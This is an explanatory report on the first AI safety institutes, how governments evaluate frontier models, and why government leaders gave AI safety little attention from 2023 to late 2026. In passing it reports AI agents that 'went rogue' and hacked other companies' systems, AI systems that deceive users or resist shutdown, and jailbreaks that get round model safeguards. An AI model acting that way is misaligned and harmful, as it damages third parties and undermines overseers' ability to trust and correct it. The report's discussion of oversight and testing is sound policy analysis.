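# Why AI safety receives little attention from government leaders, and the state of the AI safety institutes in 2024

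## What is an AI safety institute, and where does it sit in a government?

An AI safety institute is a government body whose technical staff study and test advanced artificial intelligence (AI), usually without power to regulate the companies that build it. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, at the time of an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England, and Japan followed in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) lists seven jurisdictions that had such a body, or something close to it, by October 2024. The other four were the European Union, Singapore, Canada and France.

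Most of these bodies were small, new and some way below the head of government. That description is now out of date. Britain's institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and its American counterpart has changed its name twice, most recently to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The vocabulary and basic design still date from 2023 and 2024. Later sections cover these and the other institutes up to December 2026.

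### The main terms

AI safety is the effort to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, whether through misuse, malfunction or people losing control of a system. For example, it includes keeping a chatbot from helping someone make a chemical weapon. Governments and scientists have defined its scope differently. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023), the British institute's founding paper, included almost any harm from AI, deliberate or accidental, to one person or to the whole world, from biased outputs to weapons. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks into malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and systemic risks. The British paper used a separate term, "AI security", for protecting AI systems themselves against attack and theft. In the institute's present name, "security"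 has more to do with national security.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from the American company Anthropic, was one in the autumn of 2024, but models lose that rank quickly, and it has long since fallen behind. In a recent comparison of hacking ability, the AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two Chinese models that anyone can download, performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. An institute that needs half a year to test a model may therefore be describing hacking abilities that are already freely available.

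An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. Testers usually choose a harm, write tasks that stand in for steps towards it, run the model on them and compare its score with those of human experts or earlier models. The AI Security Institute tracks the longest hacking tasks that models can complete on their own, and by 2026 the length of those tasks was doubling every few months. Its early tests, in the first half of 2024, also covered expert knowledge of chemistry and biology, the ability to carry out a series of actions without a human, and "jailbreaks", which are tricks that users employ to get round a model's safeguards.

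Tests are better at showing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one, because the testers may have failed to draw the ability out. The British department acknowledged from the start that evaluators can underestimate a system, and it ruled out declaring any system "safe". techUK (2024), the trade association of the British technology industry, accordingly described the institute's tests as early warnings of potential harm. It added that the institute would keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation.

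Pre-deployment access means that a company lets outside testers examine a model before its release. The AI Security Institute announced one such case on 19 November 2024, a joint British and American evaluation of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With "black-box" access, testers send prompts and read the answers, as a customer would, while "white-box" access lets them examine the model's inner workings. They may get the finished product or an earlier version not yet tuned to refuse dangerous requests. Variengien and Martinet (2024), in *AI Safety Institutes*, called both distinctions pivotal and warned that the ordinary programming interface may not be enough for a thorough evaluation. A test of the finished product can miss what the model would do if someone removed its refusals.

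### What the first institutes had in common

Araujo and colleagues grouped the British, American and Japanese institutes as the "first wave" and found that they shared three traits. All were technical institutions inside government, all had a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI rather than government work on AI in general, and none had regulatory powers.

Being part of government gave the institutes public money and authority. It probably also made companies more willing to listen to them, since companies that refused to cooperate risked firmer rules. It could also give the institutes access to sensitive information held by other agencies. The institutes were technical largely because of whom they hired. The American institute, for example, recruited Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training chatbots on human ratings of their answers.

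Araujo and colleagues gave a reason for the institutes' lack of regulatory power. They argued that a body that distributes money or makes political appointments needs elaborate procedures to stay fair and open, while small expert teams without such duties can keep up with a fast-moving field and avoid some of the political fighting. This is plausible, but in October 2024 the argument rested on three bodies that were all less than a year old, and only the British one had published significant work on concrete evaluations.

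Evaluation was the institutes' central job, and the same paper groups the rest of their work around it into three functions: research, standards and cooperation. Research meant finding out, in a way that others could repeat, which abilities of a model present a threat. This work included Inspect, the testing framework that the British institute released for anyone to use. Standards work meant turning one team's test or practice into a procedure that others could adopt. The American institute made a start in July 2024 with draft guidelines on managing the misuse of powerful models. Cooperation meant connecting governments, companies and researchers, who can understand one another more easily when they share a set of tests.

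These functions summarize what the institutes did collectively, and no single institute had to perform them all. The British founding paper divided the work into evaluations, foundational research and information exchange. Britain left standard-setting to a separate AI Standards Hub under the Alan Turing Institute. Japan's institute announced that it would do no research and development of its own.

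### The layers of a government

The head of a government is a prime minister or, in the United States, the president. Below the head is the cabinet, a group of senior ministers who advise on or decide major policy. These ministers run ministries, most of which are called departments in Britain and America. A ministry may oversee agencies, which have a specialised task and their own management. Ministries and agencies both divide into smaller units, and the first-wave institutes were such units. Their places in government in 2024 were as follows:

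| Layer | Britain | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of government | Prime minister | President | Prime minister |
| Ministry | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Department of Commerce | Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry |
| Agency | None | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Information-technology Promotion Agency |
| Unit | AI Safety Institute | US AI Safety Institute | Japan AI Safety Institute |

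A unit's report normally goes to the head of its agency, then to officials in the ministry, then to the minister, who judges whether the cabinet or the head of government needs to hear about it. Each of these readers has other business and may shorten the report or not pass it on. Funding comes down through the same layers. A ministry divides its budget among its units, so the unit competes with the others for money, and someone two levels up can cut its share without the head of government noticing. In 2024 the American institute, which had about a dozen staff and $10 million, had an agency and a ministry above it. The British institute had only a ministry above it, but its founders made its funding conditional on a continuing need for that level of spending.

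Both governments have since tried to shorten the reporting chain. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), Britain decided in July 2026 to divide the science department's functions among other ministries and move the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and the cabinet. A new AI Taskforce was placed in the prime minister's own office. Jade Leung is now both the institute's vice-chair and the taskforce's security adviser, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). On 29 November 2026 the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote directly to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, which units inside a ministry do not ordinarily get to do. His office published the letter the next day.

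In October 2026, the Trump administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials from the Commerce Department to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by the news website The Information, cited a White House official who attributed the move to coordination problems with Commerce and wanted CAISSI's leaders closer to White House decisions on AI.

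But a place near the top can be temporary. Britain's Government Digital Service began in the Cabinet Office in 2011, moved to the science department in 2024 and faced another move in 2026, to the culture department. Civil Service World's *What does a century of MoG changes tell us about Burnham’s approach* ("MoG" stands for "machinery of government") links success at the centre of government to the political influence of whoever is in charge, which can be lost in a reshuffle. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, warns that reorganisation can cost hundreds of millions of pounds once lost productivity is included, and that breaking up the science department created uncertainty for research institutions that had benefited from its dedicated focus and funding.

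### Regulators, standards bodies and intelligence agencies

A regulator enforces legally binding rules and can demand documents from companies and punish violations, whereas a first-wave institute could only ask for cooperation. The British institute's founding paper left decisions about releasing models to others, in practice the developers. The EU AI Office, the European Commission body that applies the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models, combines the two roles. Its safety unit does the work of an institute, and the Act empowers the office to request information from developers and impose sanctions.

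Standards bodies, of which the International Organization for Standardization is the best known, write technical specifications that companies in many countries can follow. They have to include all interested parties and are often slow, and the hope in 2024 was that safety institutes would supply them with expertise and tested methods faster than they could produce their own. The American institute is not clearly separate from a standards body, because it belongs to NIST, the national measurement and standards agency. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a web page that the agency revised in September 2026, lists research, testing, guidelines and standards together as parts of its AI work.

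An AI safety institute tests models with the developer's cooperation, or tests models already on the market, and publishes part of what it finds. An intelligence agency collects secret information, often without the knowledge of the people it concerns, and reports to a small group of senior leaders. Their work overlaps somewhat on national security. Finding out whether a model could help to build a weapon requires very sensitive knowledge, so the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology argued that only governments can run national security evaluations. It planned for the institute to draw on specialists from the defence and national security community. Publication of such findings is restricted, so outsiders see only some of an institute's results.

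### Four measures of strength

AI safety institutes differ in how close they are to the head of government, how much legal power, money and staff they have, and how much access they have to AI models. An institute that is strong in one area is not necessarily strong in the others.

An institute's closeness to government leaders depends partly on the number of layers between them, as counted in the table above. It also depends on whether its findings reach those leaders, since a unit placed high in the government may still have a head whom nobody consults.

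The first-wave institutes had no legal power, meaning authority under a statute to demand information, require a test or impose a fine. In Britain, a proposed Frontier AI Bill would have made evaluations mandatory, but no such law had passed as of early 2026, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). The same paper notes that the British institute's mandate shifted twice in 15 months, from broad AI safety towards national security. Ministers can change a body's mandate more easily when no statute sets it.

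Published funding figures for the institutes are hard to compare because they cover different periods and purposes. Araujo and colleagues listed £100 million until 2030 for Britain, $10 million for 2024/2025 for the United States, C$50 million for Canada and €46.5 million in set-up funding for the EU AI Office. The British figure is also doubtful. In the institute's founding paper, £100 million was the initial investment in its predecessor, a government taskforce, and the institute was to receive the equivalent of the taskforce's 2024–25 budget every year for the rest of the decade. Annual spending and the number of technical staff make a fairer comparison. Computing power also matters, and the British institute was promised priority access to the national AI supercomputers.

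Access to models covers which models an institute can examine, how early and how thoroughly, and whether it has a legal right to do so or relies on companies' voluntary cooperation. In 2024 the British and American institutes relied on voluntary cooperation. The leading companies had pledged access to the British taskforce, and in August Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with the American institute. Without access, even a well-funded and well-staffed institute can test only models already on the market. Variengien and Martinet pointed out that the EU AI Office had legal guarantees of access that most of its counterparts lacked. Yet Araujo and colleagues thought the office was unlikely to work at the forefront of evaluation except in partnership with Britain and America, given its resources, talent and links to the top companies.

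## How much attention have government leaders given AI safety?

Heads of government have paid varying attention to AI safety, so whether they ignore it depends on the period. They held a summit on the subject in November 2023, but in 2025 their attention shifted toward the economic gains they hoped AI would bring. Interest returned in the autumn of 2026, when an American president and a British prime minister each took up AI safety personally.

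The claim also depends on what counts as attention. A leader can be preoccupied with AI as a source of investment, or as a contest with China, and hardly think about its dangers. Speeches and declarations take little effort. Spending, staffing and legislation are better evidence of priorities, because they use resources that a government could have put toward other problems.

### Four summits

Rishi Sunak's government convened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Its stated purpose was to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI (UK government, *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park*, 2023). *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI* (James and Suleiman, 2023) reports that the United States and China both agreed to the declaration. The participating countries agreed to look for shared safety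 risks, but none took on a legal duty.

A smaller group discussed testing on the second day of the Bletchley summit. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists leaders representing ten countries and the European Union, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Google and France's Mistral AI. China, which had agreed to the declaration a day earlier, is not on the list. The companies' cooperation was again voluntary. Still, the summit led to action. The first two institutes date from that time, and Britain gave its institute substantial funding.

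South Korea and Britain co-hosted the next summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. Leaders of the G7 countries, South Korea, Singapore and Australia took part, as did representatives of the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD. They adopted the Seoul Declaration and agreed to connect their safety institutes in an international network. The summit's title already omitted the word "safety", though safety was still the main subject.

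That changed at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, chaired by France's president, Emmanuel Macron, and India's prime minister, Narendra Modi. Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) reports that more than 100 countries attended. Fifty-eight of them signed a statement in favour of "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). The signatories warned against market concentration and wanted more countries to have access to the technology. The most tangible results were an observatory for AI's energy use, under the International Energy Agency, and a coalition of companies for sustainable AI. The American vice-president, JD Vance, spoke dismissively of "hand-wringing about safety".

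The United States and Britain both declined to sign the statement from the 2025 leaders' summit. Their refusal is weak evidence of their views on safety, since the statement was largely about other things. Britain's science secretary, Peter Kyle, told the Munich Security Conference the same month that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic, though the leaders' own summit had moved on from safety.

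The fourth summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, went further in the same direction. Modi opened it, Macron spoke, and more than 20 heads of state attended. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) put the number of visitors at 300,000 and called the event more of a trade show than a policy conference. The summit's theme was the spread of AI, particularly to poorer countries that feared being left out. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published the final declaration with the names of 90 countries and two international organisations. The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times and does not contain the word "safety".

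The declaration has a passage on "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI, but Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in it. Separately, Fortune (2026) reported that leading AI developers had endorsed two voluntary safety commitments that the Indian government had announced.

The United States signed the declaration this time. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, said in Delhi that his government rejected global governance of AI altogether, and Brookings suggested that Washington could accept the declaration because nothing in it was binding. Safety was still on the programme. The scientist Yoshua Bengio presented the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and specialists discussed how to test models that had become too capable for existing benchmarks. But these discussions were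 mostly among experts one or two levels below the leaders.

Support for the summits' main texts grew from 28 countries and the European Union at Bletchley to 90 countries and two organisations in Delhi, while the texts' safety content shrank. The two trends are probably connected, because most governments can more easily sign a text about sharing AI's benefits than one about the dangers of models that only a few countries can build.

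### The White House pact of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump hosted a White House lunch for the heads of the largest American AI companies. He then led them out to the driveway and took reporters' questions for about half an hour. That evening he published an accord signed by himself, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk, the founder of xAI (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

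The companies promised "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls worked, and a board committee at each company to study the auditors' reports. They also promised to keep their AI tools from hacking into systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Trump called the voluntary accord "morally binding", but its text says only that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time. Amodei said at the event that how to address the risks was still under discussion.

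The president had several reasons to act. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents had gone rogue and hacked other companies' systems. Midterm elections were five weeks away, and communities across the country were fighting data centre construction. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 17 to 20 September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development. Trump used the same appearance to defend the rapid building of data centres, so the meeting was about both safety and protecting the industry's expansion from public anger.

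Within days, in early October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, having already told agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reported that the director of national intelligence would lead it and that Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, would take part. Few subjects get a group that senior. But the force has no statutory authority, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, so it cannot by itself compel a company to do anything.

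AI safety received far more publicity than resources. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the administration had not explained by 8 November how it would check whether the companies kept their promises. The American institute, the obvious body to do this, had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget was still $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. Trump had also commissioned a report on AI's risks from his science advisers, which was still in progress.

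### Burnham's statement of November 2026

Andy Burnham became Britain's prime minister in July 2026. In September he said he would use the country's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to broker a global AI agreement. He was pitching Britain as an honest broker, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). His diplomatic plan had little detail at that point.

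On 30 November Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior members of parliament (MPs) who question the prime minister. One of them, Liam Byrne, asked about AI-enabled attacks and about companies that use AI to improve AI. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the prime minister said he had taken considerable advice before answering and wanted to start "a new conversation about AI". He then read from the AI Security Institute's letter of 29 November. The institute believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it.

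Burnham proposed four principles for an international agreement:

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and can step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, possibly from inside the companies.
- AI serves good purposes, and developers keep it away from people who would misuse it.

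Burnham hopes the G20 will adopt them in a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) also announced an AI Cabinet Committee chaired by Burnham. He had spoken to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that weekend and planned to call Sam Altman of OpenAI.

Burnham can create and chair a cabinet committee on his own. That makes ministers deal with AI regularly, although the committee covers its opportunities as well as its dangers. The AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. But the compact needs the consent of the other G20 members, including the United States, which had rejected global governance of AI nine months earlier. The G20 leaders will not meet in Britain until November 2027. Burnham accepted that the world could not wait that long, according to The Straits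 Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

On 2 December, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the British government would seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from parliament for stronger oversight at home. The government did promise to pass its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which obliges essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours and brings data centres under its rules. Those measures may limit the damage from AI-enabled attacks, but they do not require developers to test their frontier models.

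Prime Minister Burnham's office cited £500 million in new funding from the latest Budget, on top of £200 million from an earlier spending review. The £500 million covers testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. Only the testing is clearly the kind of work the institute does, and the office gave no breakdown, so it is hard to say how much of the money is for safety.

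It is uncertain how long this attention will last. Burnham found it "unbelievable" how quickly the issue had grown since July. A cyberattack had just knocked services offline at the Department for Work and Pensions, apparently with the help of AI, and Britain's cybersecurity centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Interest that rises with an alarming event can fall again when the news changes, and the shift away from safety between the Bletchley and Paris summits took only 15 months.

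### What legislators know

Most legislators lack the advisers and institutes that brief heads of government. Some of the most direct evidence of what legislators know comes from ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, ControlAI's policy adviser García Martínez (2025) described meetings with more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Just over a third were MPs, about as many sat in the House of Lords, and the rest belonged to the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

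By this account, 80–85% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI. Most of their experience came from occasionally using a chatbot such as ChatGPT, for instance to help write a speech. One staff member thought ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones". One parliamentarian assumed that a company's board would stop any system that posed unacceptable risks.

Their staff could do little to make up for this. An MP typically had three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems, and some members of the Lords had no dedicated staff. Most of the staff who met García Martínez knew little about AI. They often said they wanted to learn more but had no time.

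*What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, a later article by García Martínez, covers 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026. Parliamentarians attended 126 of them, and only staff attended the other 14. MPs made up 42% of the sample, members of the Lords 35% and members of the devolved legislatures 22%. Many were very surprised to learn that AI systems that deceive their users or resist being shut down were not programmed to do so. Party affected the meetings less than personal background, such as training in computer science or having a child who worked in technology.

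These figures call for caution because a campaign group is reporting on its own work, and its estimate of familiarity rests on the impressions of the people giving the briefings. The parliamentarians were also not a random sample. García Martínez began with those known to be interested in AI, then wrote to others without an introduction, followed up persistently and asked each one to suggest colleagues. People who accept a 45-minute meeting about AI risk are probably more curious about it than those who ignore the email, which would mean the rest of parliament knew even less. But experts may also have turned down a beginner's briefing. Most of these legislators plausibly did know little, but the exact percentage does not necessarily hold for parliament as a whole.

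ControlAI also asked the parliamentarians to support a public statement. In it, signatories noted that leading scientists and company heads had called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and urged Britain to introduce binding regulation of the most powerful systems. The first MPs and parliamentary staff to see the statement had warned ControlAI that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". One in three of the parliamentarians it met had signed by May 2025, and the total passed 100 by February 2026.

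By 5 May 2026 there were 125 signatories, according to an assessment co-written by lgonza, a member of a volunteer community that ControlAI staff helped to found, which the article declares as a conflict of interest. It estimates that about 48.5% of politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting. Of the signatories, 93 sat in the Westminster parliament, split almost evenly between its two houses, so roughly one MP in 14 had signed. Signing is evidence of concern and, because the names are public, of some political courage. It is weaker evidence of understanding, and it doesn't commit anyone to vote for a particular law.

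Some of the signatories later raised the issue in Parliament. lgonza counts two House of Lords debates on superintelligence and extinction risk. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to the cyber security bill, with 11 co-sponsors from three parties. The amendment would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to be shut down in an emergency that threatened lives, national security or critical infrastructure. The House of Commons had not considered it by early May. When Burnham's office described the bill in November, it mentioned a government amendment for a review of whether government services should come under the new rules, but did not mention a shutdown power.

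There is less evidence about the United States. García Martínez quotes an American advocate, writing as Mass_Driver, who met with congressional offices in December 2024. At least five of them were very surprised to hear that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. Another office asked for material to help explain what a data centre was. These are anecdotes, and they are old by the standards of the field. ABC News reported that by August 2026 members of Congress knew enough to ask why the American institute had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems.

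### Ministers' diaries

Ministers, by contrast, had time for AI in general. From government disclosures, lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 meetings about AI between British ministers and the AI industry or its supporters from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025. The science department held 314 of these, about five a week. Industry participants outnumbered all others by 8.7 to one in that department's AI meetings. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings there, while all non-industry groups combined had 28.

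The count leaves out informal contacts and meetings with political advisers. It also doesn't show what anyone discussed, so some of the meetings with developers could have been about safety. Burnham told the Liaison Committee that part of his concern came from the AI companies, where some people were becoming worried about the speed of progress and wanted governments to intervene. In 2025, British ministers were giving AI a great deal of attention and hearing about it mainly from the companies that sell it.

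### The answer by period

The evidence is fullest for Britain and the United States, and the judgements in this table apply mainly to their leaders.

| Period | Leaders' attention to AI safety | Money, staff and law behind it |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 to 2024 | High around Bletchley and Seoul, but in short bursts | New institutes, well funded in Britain and small in America; companies' cooperation voluntary |
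| 2025 | Low, although interest in AI as a business was intense | Institutes continued under new names; no binding result from Paris |
| January to August 2026 | Low at the Delhi summit; growing among British legislators | Voluntary commitments only; British institute to move closer to the prime minister |
| September to early December 2026 | High, with Trump and Burnham both personally involved | Voluntary pact and a $10 million institute in America; new money in Britain, with a dedicated AI law postponed |

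## Why has AI safety received so little attention from leaders?

A good explanation has to account for why leaders usually pay little attention to AI safety, and why their attention rose in 2023, fell in 2025 and returned in 2026. The explanations below are compatible, and several are probably partly true.

### Disasters that nobody has experienced

In *The tragedy of the uncommons* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener gives a psychological and political account of why societies neglect rare catastrophes. The title plays on the "tragedy of the commons", in which many people ruin a resource they share, such as a fishery. Societies can escape that tragedy because they learn from experience. Fishermen notice that the catch is shrinking and eventually agree on limits. The catastrophes Wiener describes are so rare that nobody gets the chance to learn from them.

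Wiener names three mechanisms. Under the "unavailability heuristic", people judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall an example, so a disaster without examples seems unlikely. Officials can show a minister photographs, repair bills and a list of past mistakes from floods, but for most of the period since 2023 they could only describe scenarios for losing control of an AI system. "Mass numbing" means that concern does not grow in proportion to the number of victims. "Underdeterrence" means that the threat of a lawsuit or punishment deters less when the damage would far exceed anything the culprit could pay.

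The history of pandemics supports Wiener's account. *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (Nathan and Hyams, 2021) reports that a senior government adviser said in late 2019 that the world would probably take pandemic preparedness seriously only after something had happened, as the United States had rethought its homeland security only after 11 September 2001. Covid-19 spread around the world within months.

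AI fits the theory less neatly. Wiener expects experts to worry more than the public about rare catastrophes, whereas the public often worries more about familiar dangers. But AI experts are divided, and by September 2026 polling found that most Americans were worried too. Governments also held the Bletchley summit without an AI disaster to prompt them. Wiener warns that a precaution against one catastrophic risk may make another worse. For example, a country that slowed its own AI developers might leave the lead to a less careful country.

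### What voters reward

A government that prevents a disaster has little to show voters for it. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested whether American voters still reward prevention. They combined federal spending records, disaster damage figures and results from the five presidential elections between 1988 and 2004 for nearly all of the country's 3,141 counties. They compared each county with itself over time, removed nationwide swings, and checked whether the president's party did better in counties where the federal government had spent more over the previous three years.

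Spending on disaster relief won votes for the president's party. Increasing relief from $1 to $10 per person in a county raised the party's vote share there by about 0.77 percentage points, and overall each extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. Spending on preparedness, such as flood protection and earthquake planning, had no detectable effect on votes. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that $1 spent on preparedness prevented more than $7 of damage within a single presidential term and about $15 in the long run. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government nevertheless spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness.

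Voters responded to disaster payments that went directly to individuals, such as farmers who had lost their crops, but ignored relief that served a whole community, such as money for clearing debris. They also ignored preparedness projects, even when a president started and finished them within one term, so short-sightedness doesn't seem to explain their response. If this carries over to AI, it is discouraging for the safety institutes, because individuals receive no payment when officials test a model before its release.

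Other political scientists think this research is wrong to blame voters. For *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. When respondents had to choose, 69% put prevention ahead of relief and 20% chose the reverse. Majorities of Trump voters and of people with little trust in government also preferred prevention. The preference barely weakened when respondents heard arguments for both kinds of spending. Ballot measures on disaster prevention passed as often as other ballot measures.

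Gilens and colleagues suggest that voters who want prevention fail to reward it because they often do not know about it. Relief gets coverage because the disaster is already in the news, while few reporters cover a new flood barrier. Politicians may also misread their voters. According to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, legislators typically believe that the public cares more about help after a disaster. That belief gives them little reason to publicise preparedness, so voters still do not hear about it. The surveys have weaknesses, since they used an online panel rather than a random sample, and approving of an imaginary governor has no consequences for the respondent. But they make it hard to argue that voters in democracies simply oppose prevention.

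AI also has to compete with everything else on voters' minds. In July 2026, Gallup (2026) asked 1,200 American adults to name the country's most important problem in their own words. Respondents named economic problems in 28% of interviews, the government or poor leadership in 28%, and immigration in 12%. Gallup has no category for AI. The nearest one, "advancement of computers/technology", got less than half of one percent and had not risen above 1% in any month since January. Respondents could name several problems, so this figure was not low merely because they had to pick one.

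The autumn's news about AI did not make it a top priority for voters. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reported that 84% of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote. In late October, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) listed the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran as voters' top priorities. Another survey, by the polling partnership AP-NORC, asked about AI by name and found that the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of it (EconoTimes, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*, 2026).

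Most Americans were worried about AI, but few ranked it as their top issue. Someone who fears the technology can still vote based on food prices. Opposition was strongest to AI facilities near people's homes. EconoTimes also cited a poll in which 72% opposed an AI data centre in their own community. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reported growing concern about AI's effects on the environment. A politician can respond to both complaints by moving a data centre or changing an electricity tariff, without doing anything about dangerous models.

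Even an issue that ranks low can be useful to a party. In a mid-September New York Times/Siena poll, voters trusted Republicans slightly more than Democrats to handle AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) describes this as the only good news for Republicans in the poll. Trump signed his accord with the AI companies two weeks later. The poll may have had nothing to do with the accord, but it gave his party a reason to talk about AI.

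### A problem without an owner

Governments divide their work among ministries, so a danger that no ministry is responsible for can go unaddressed without anyone deciding to ignore it. Advanced AI concerns the ministries of science, defence, trade, health and policing, but is a side issue for each of them.

Between late 2019 and 2020, Nathan and Hyams looked for this kind of neglect by interviewing 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy. Some were civil servants in the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission, and others came from companies and civil society groups. The interviews lasted 30 to 80 minutes and covered the dangers of new technology over the next 50 to 100 years and whether existing arrangements could cope with them. Many were sceptical that they could. One person who had written AI policy was unsure what the response to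 a big international AI crisis would be.

The interviewees described a shortage of time more often than a lack of concern. One compared lawmakers to single parents with three jobs. An international civil servant said that officials at bodies such as the World Bank respond to their member states' mandates, the 24-hour news cycle and rival agencies that want a bigger budget. A health security specialist said that when a health ministry asks the treasury for money for "preparedness", the treasury asks what the word means and what the return on the investment is, and there is no standard answer. Another interviewee thought that talk of global catastrophic risk scared senior leaders, and preferred the duller phrase "tail end risk mitigation".

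Nathan and Hyams concluded that the subject often "simply falls between the cracks", almost by accident. Such neglect should be fairly easy to fix. One interviewee persuaded a senior aide to a member of Congress that part of the problem deserved more attention. Although the member neither understood nor cared about the matter, the aide changed a small piece of language in a directive, which steered a significant amount of money into relevant research on ethics.

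Nathan and Hyams acknowledge that 16 interviews cannot represent all policymakers, and these took place well before ChatGPT. They also separate accidental neglect from neglect rooted in elections, economic competition and military rivalry, which reorganising government will not fix. Events since then are a harder test of their argument. From November 2023, Britain and the United States each had a public body whose main job was the risks of advanced AI, yet their leaders' attention still fell in 2025. One possible reply is that both bodies were too low in government to own the problem, since they could test models but no minister's career depended on the results.

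### Growth and the race with China

Safety rules can put the country that introduces them at a disadvantage. If testing delays a product or a legal duty drives away an investor, foreign companies may take the business, and a rival's army may get the technology first. Each government might therefore prefer that every country have safety rules, but still be unwilling to introduce them alone.

Kraus (2025) argues in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* that considerations like these changed policy across the democratic world. In a 2023 code of conduct, the G7 asked AI developers to test for biological threats and invest in cybersecurity. The G7 leaders' 2025 statement on AI did not contain the word "safety" and focused mainly on power grids and the danger of being left out of the technological revolution. NATO's revised AI strategy of 2024 had a section on misuse. A year later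 NATO planned to adopt new technologies within 24 months of identifying a need, and accepted some extra risk in exchange for speed. The European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on liability for AI, Sweden's prime minister called for a pause in applying the EU's AI Act, and the US Congress considered banning most state AI laws without replacing them with a federal law.

Rivalry with China was one cause. In the autumn of 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to acquire AI that surpasses the sharpest human minds. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Nvidia's shares suffered record losses, and an influential donor to Trump called the release "AI's Sputnik moment". Other democracies had to worry about both the United States and China. The United States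 had about 75% of the world's AI supercomputer performance at the time and China about 15%, so a European government could easily fear that caution would leave it even further behind.

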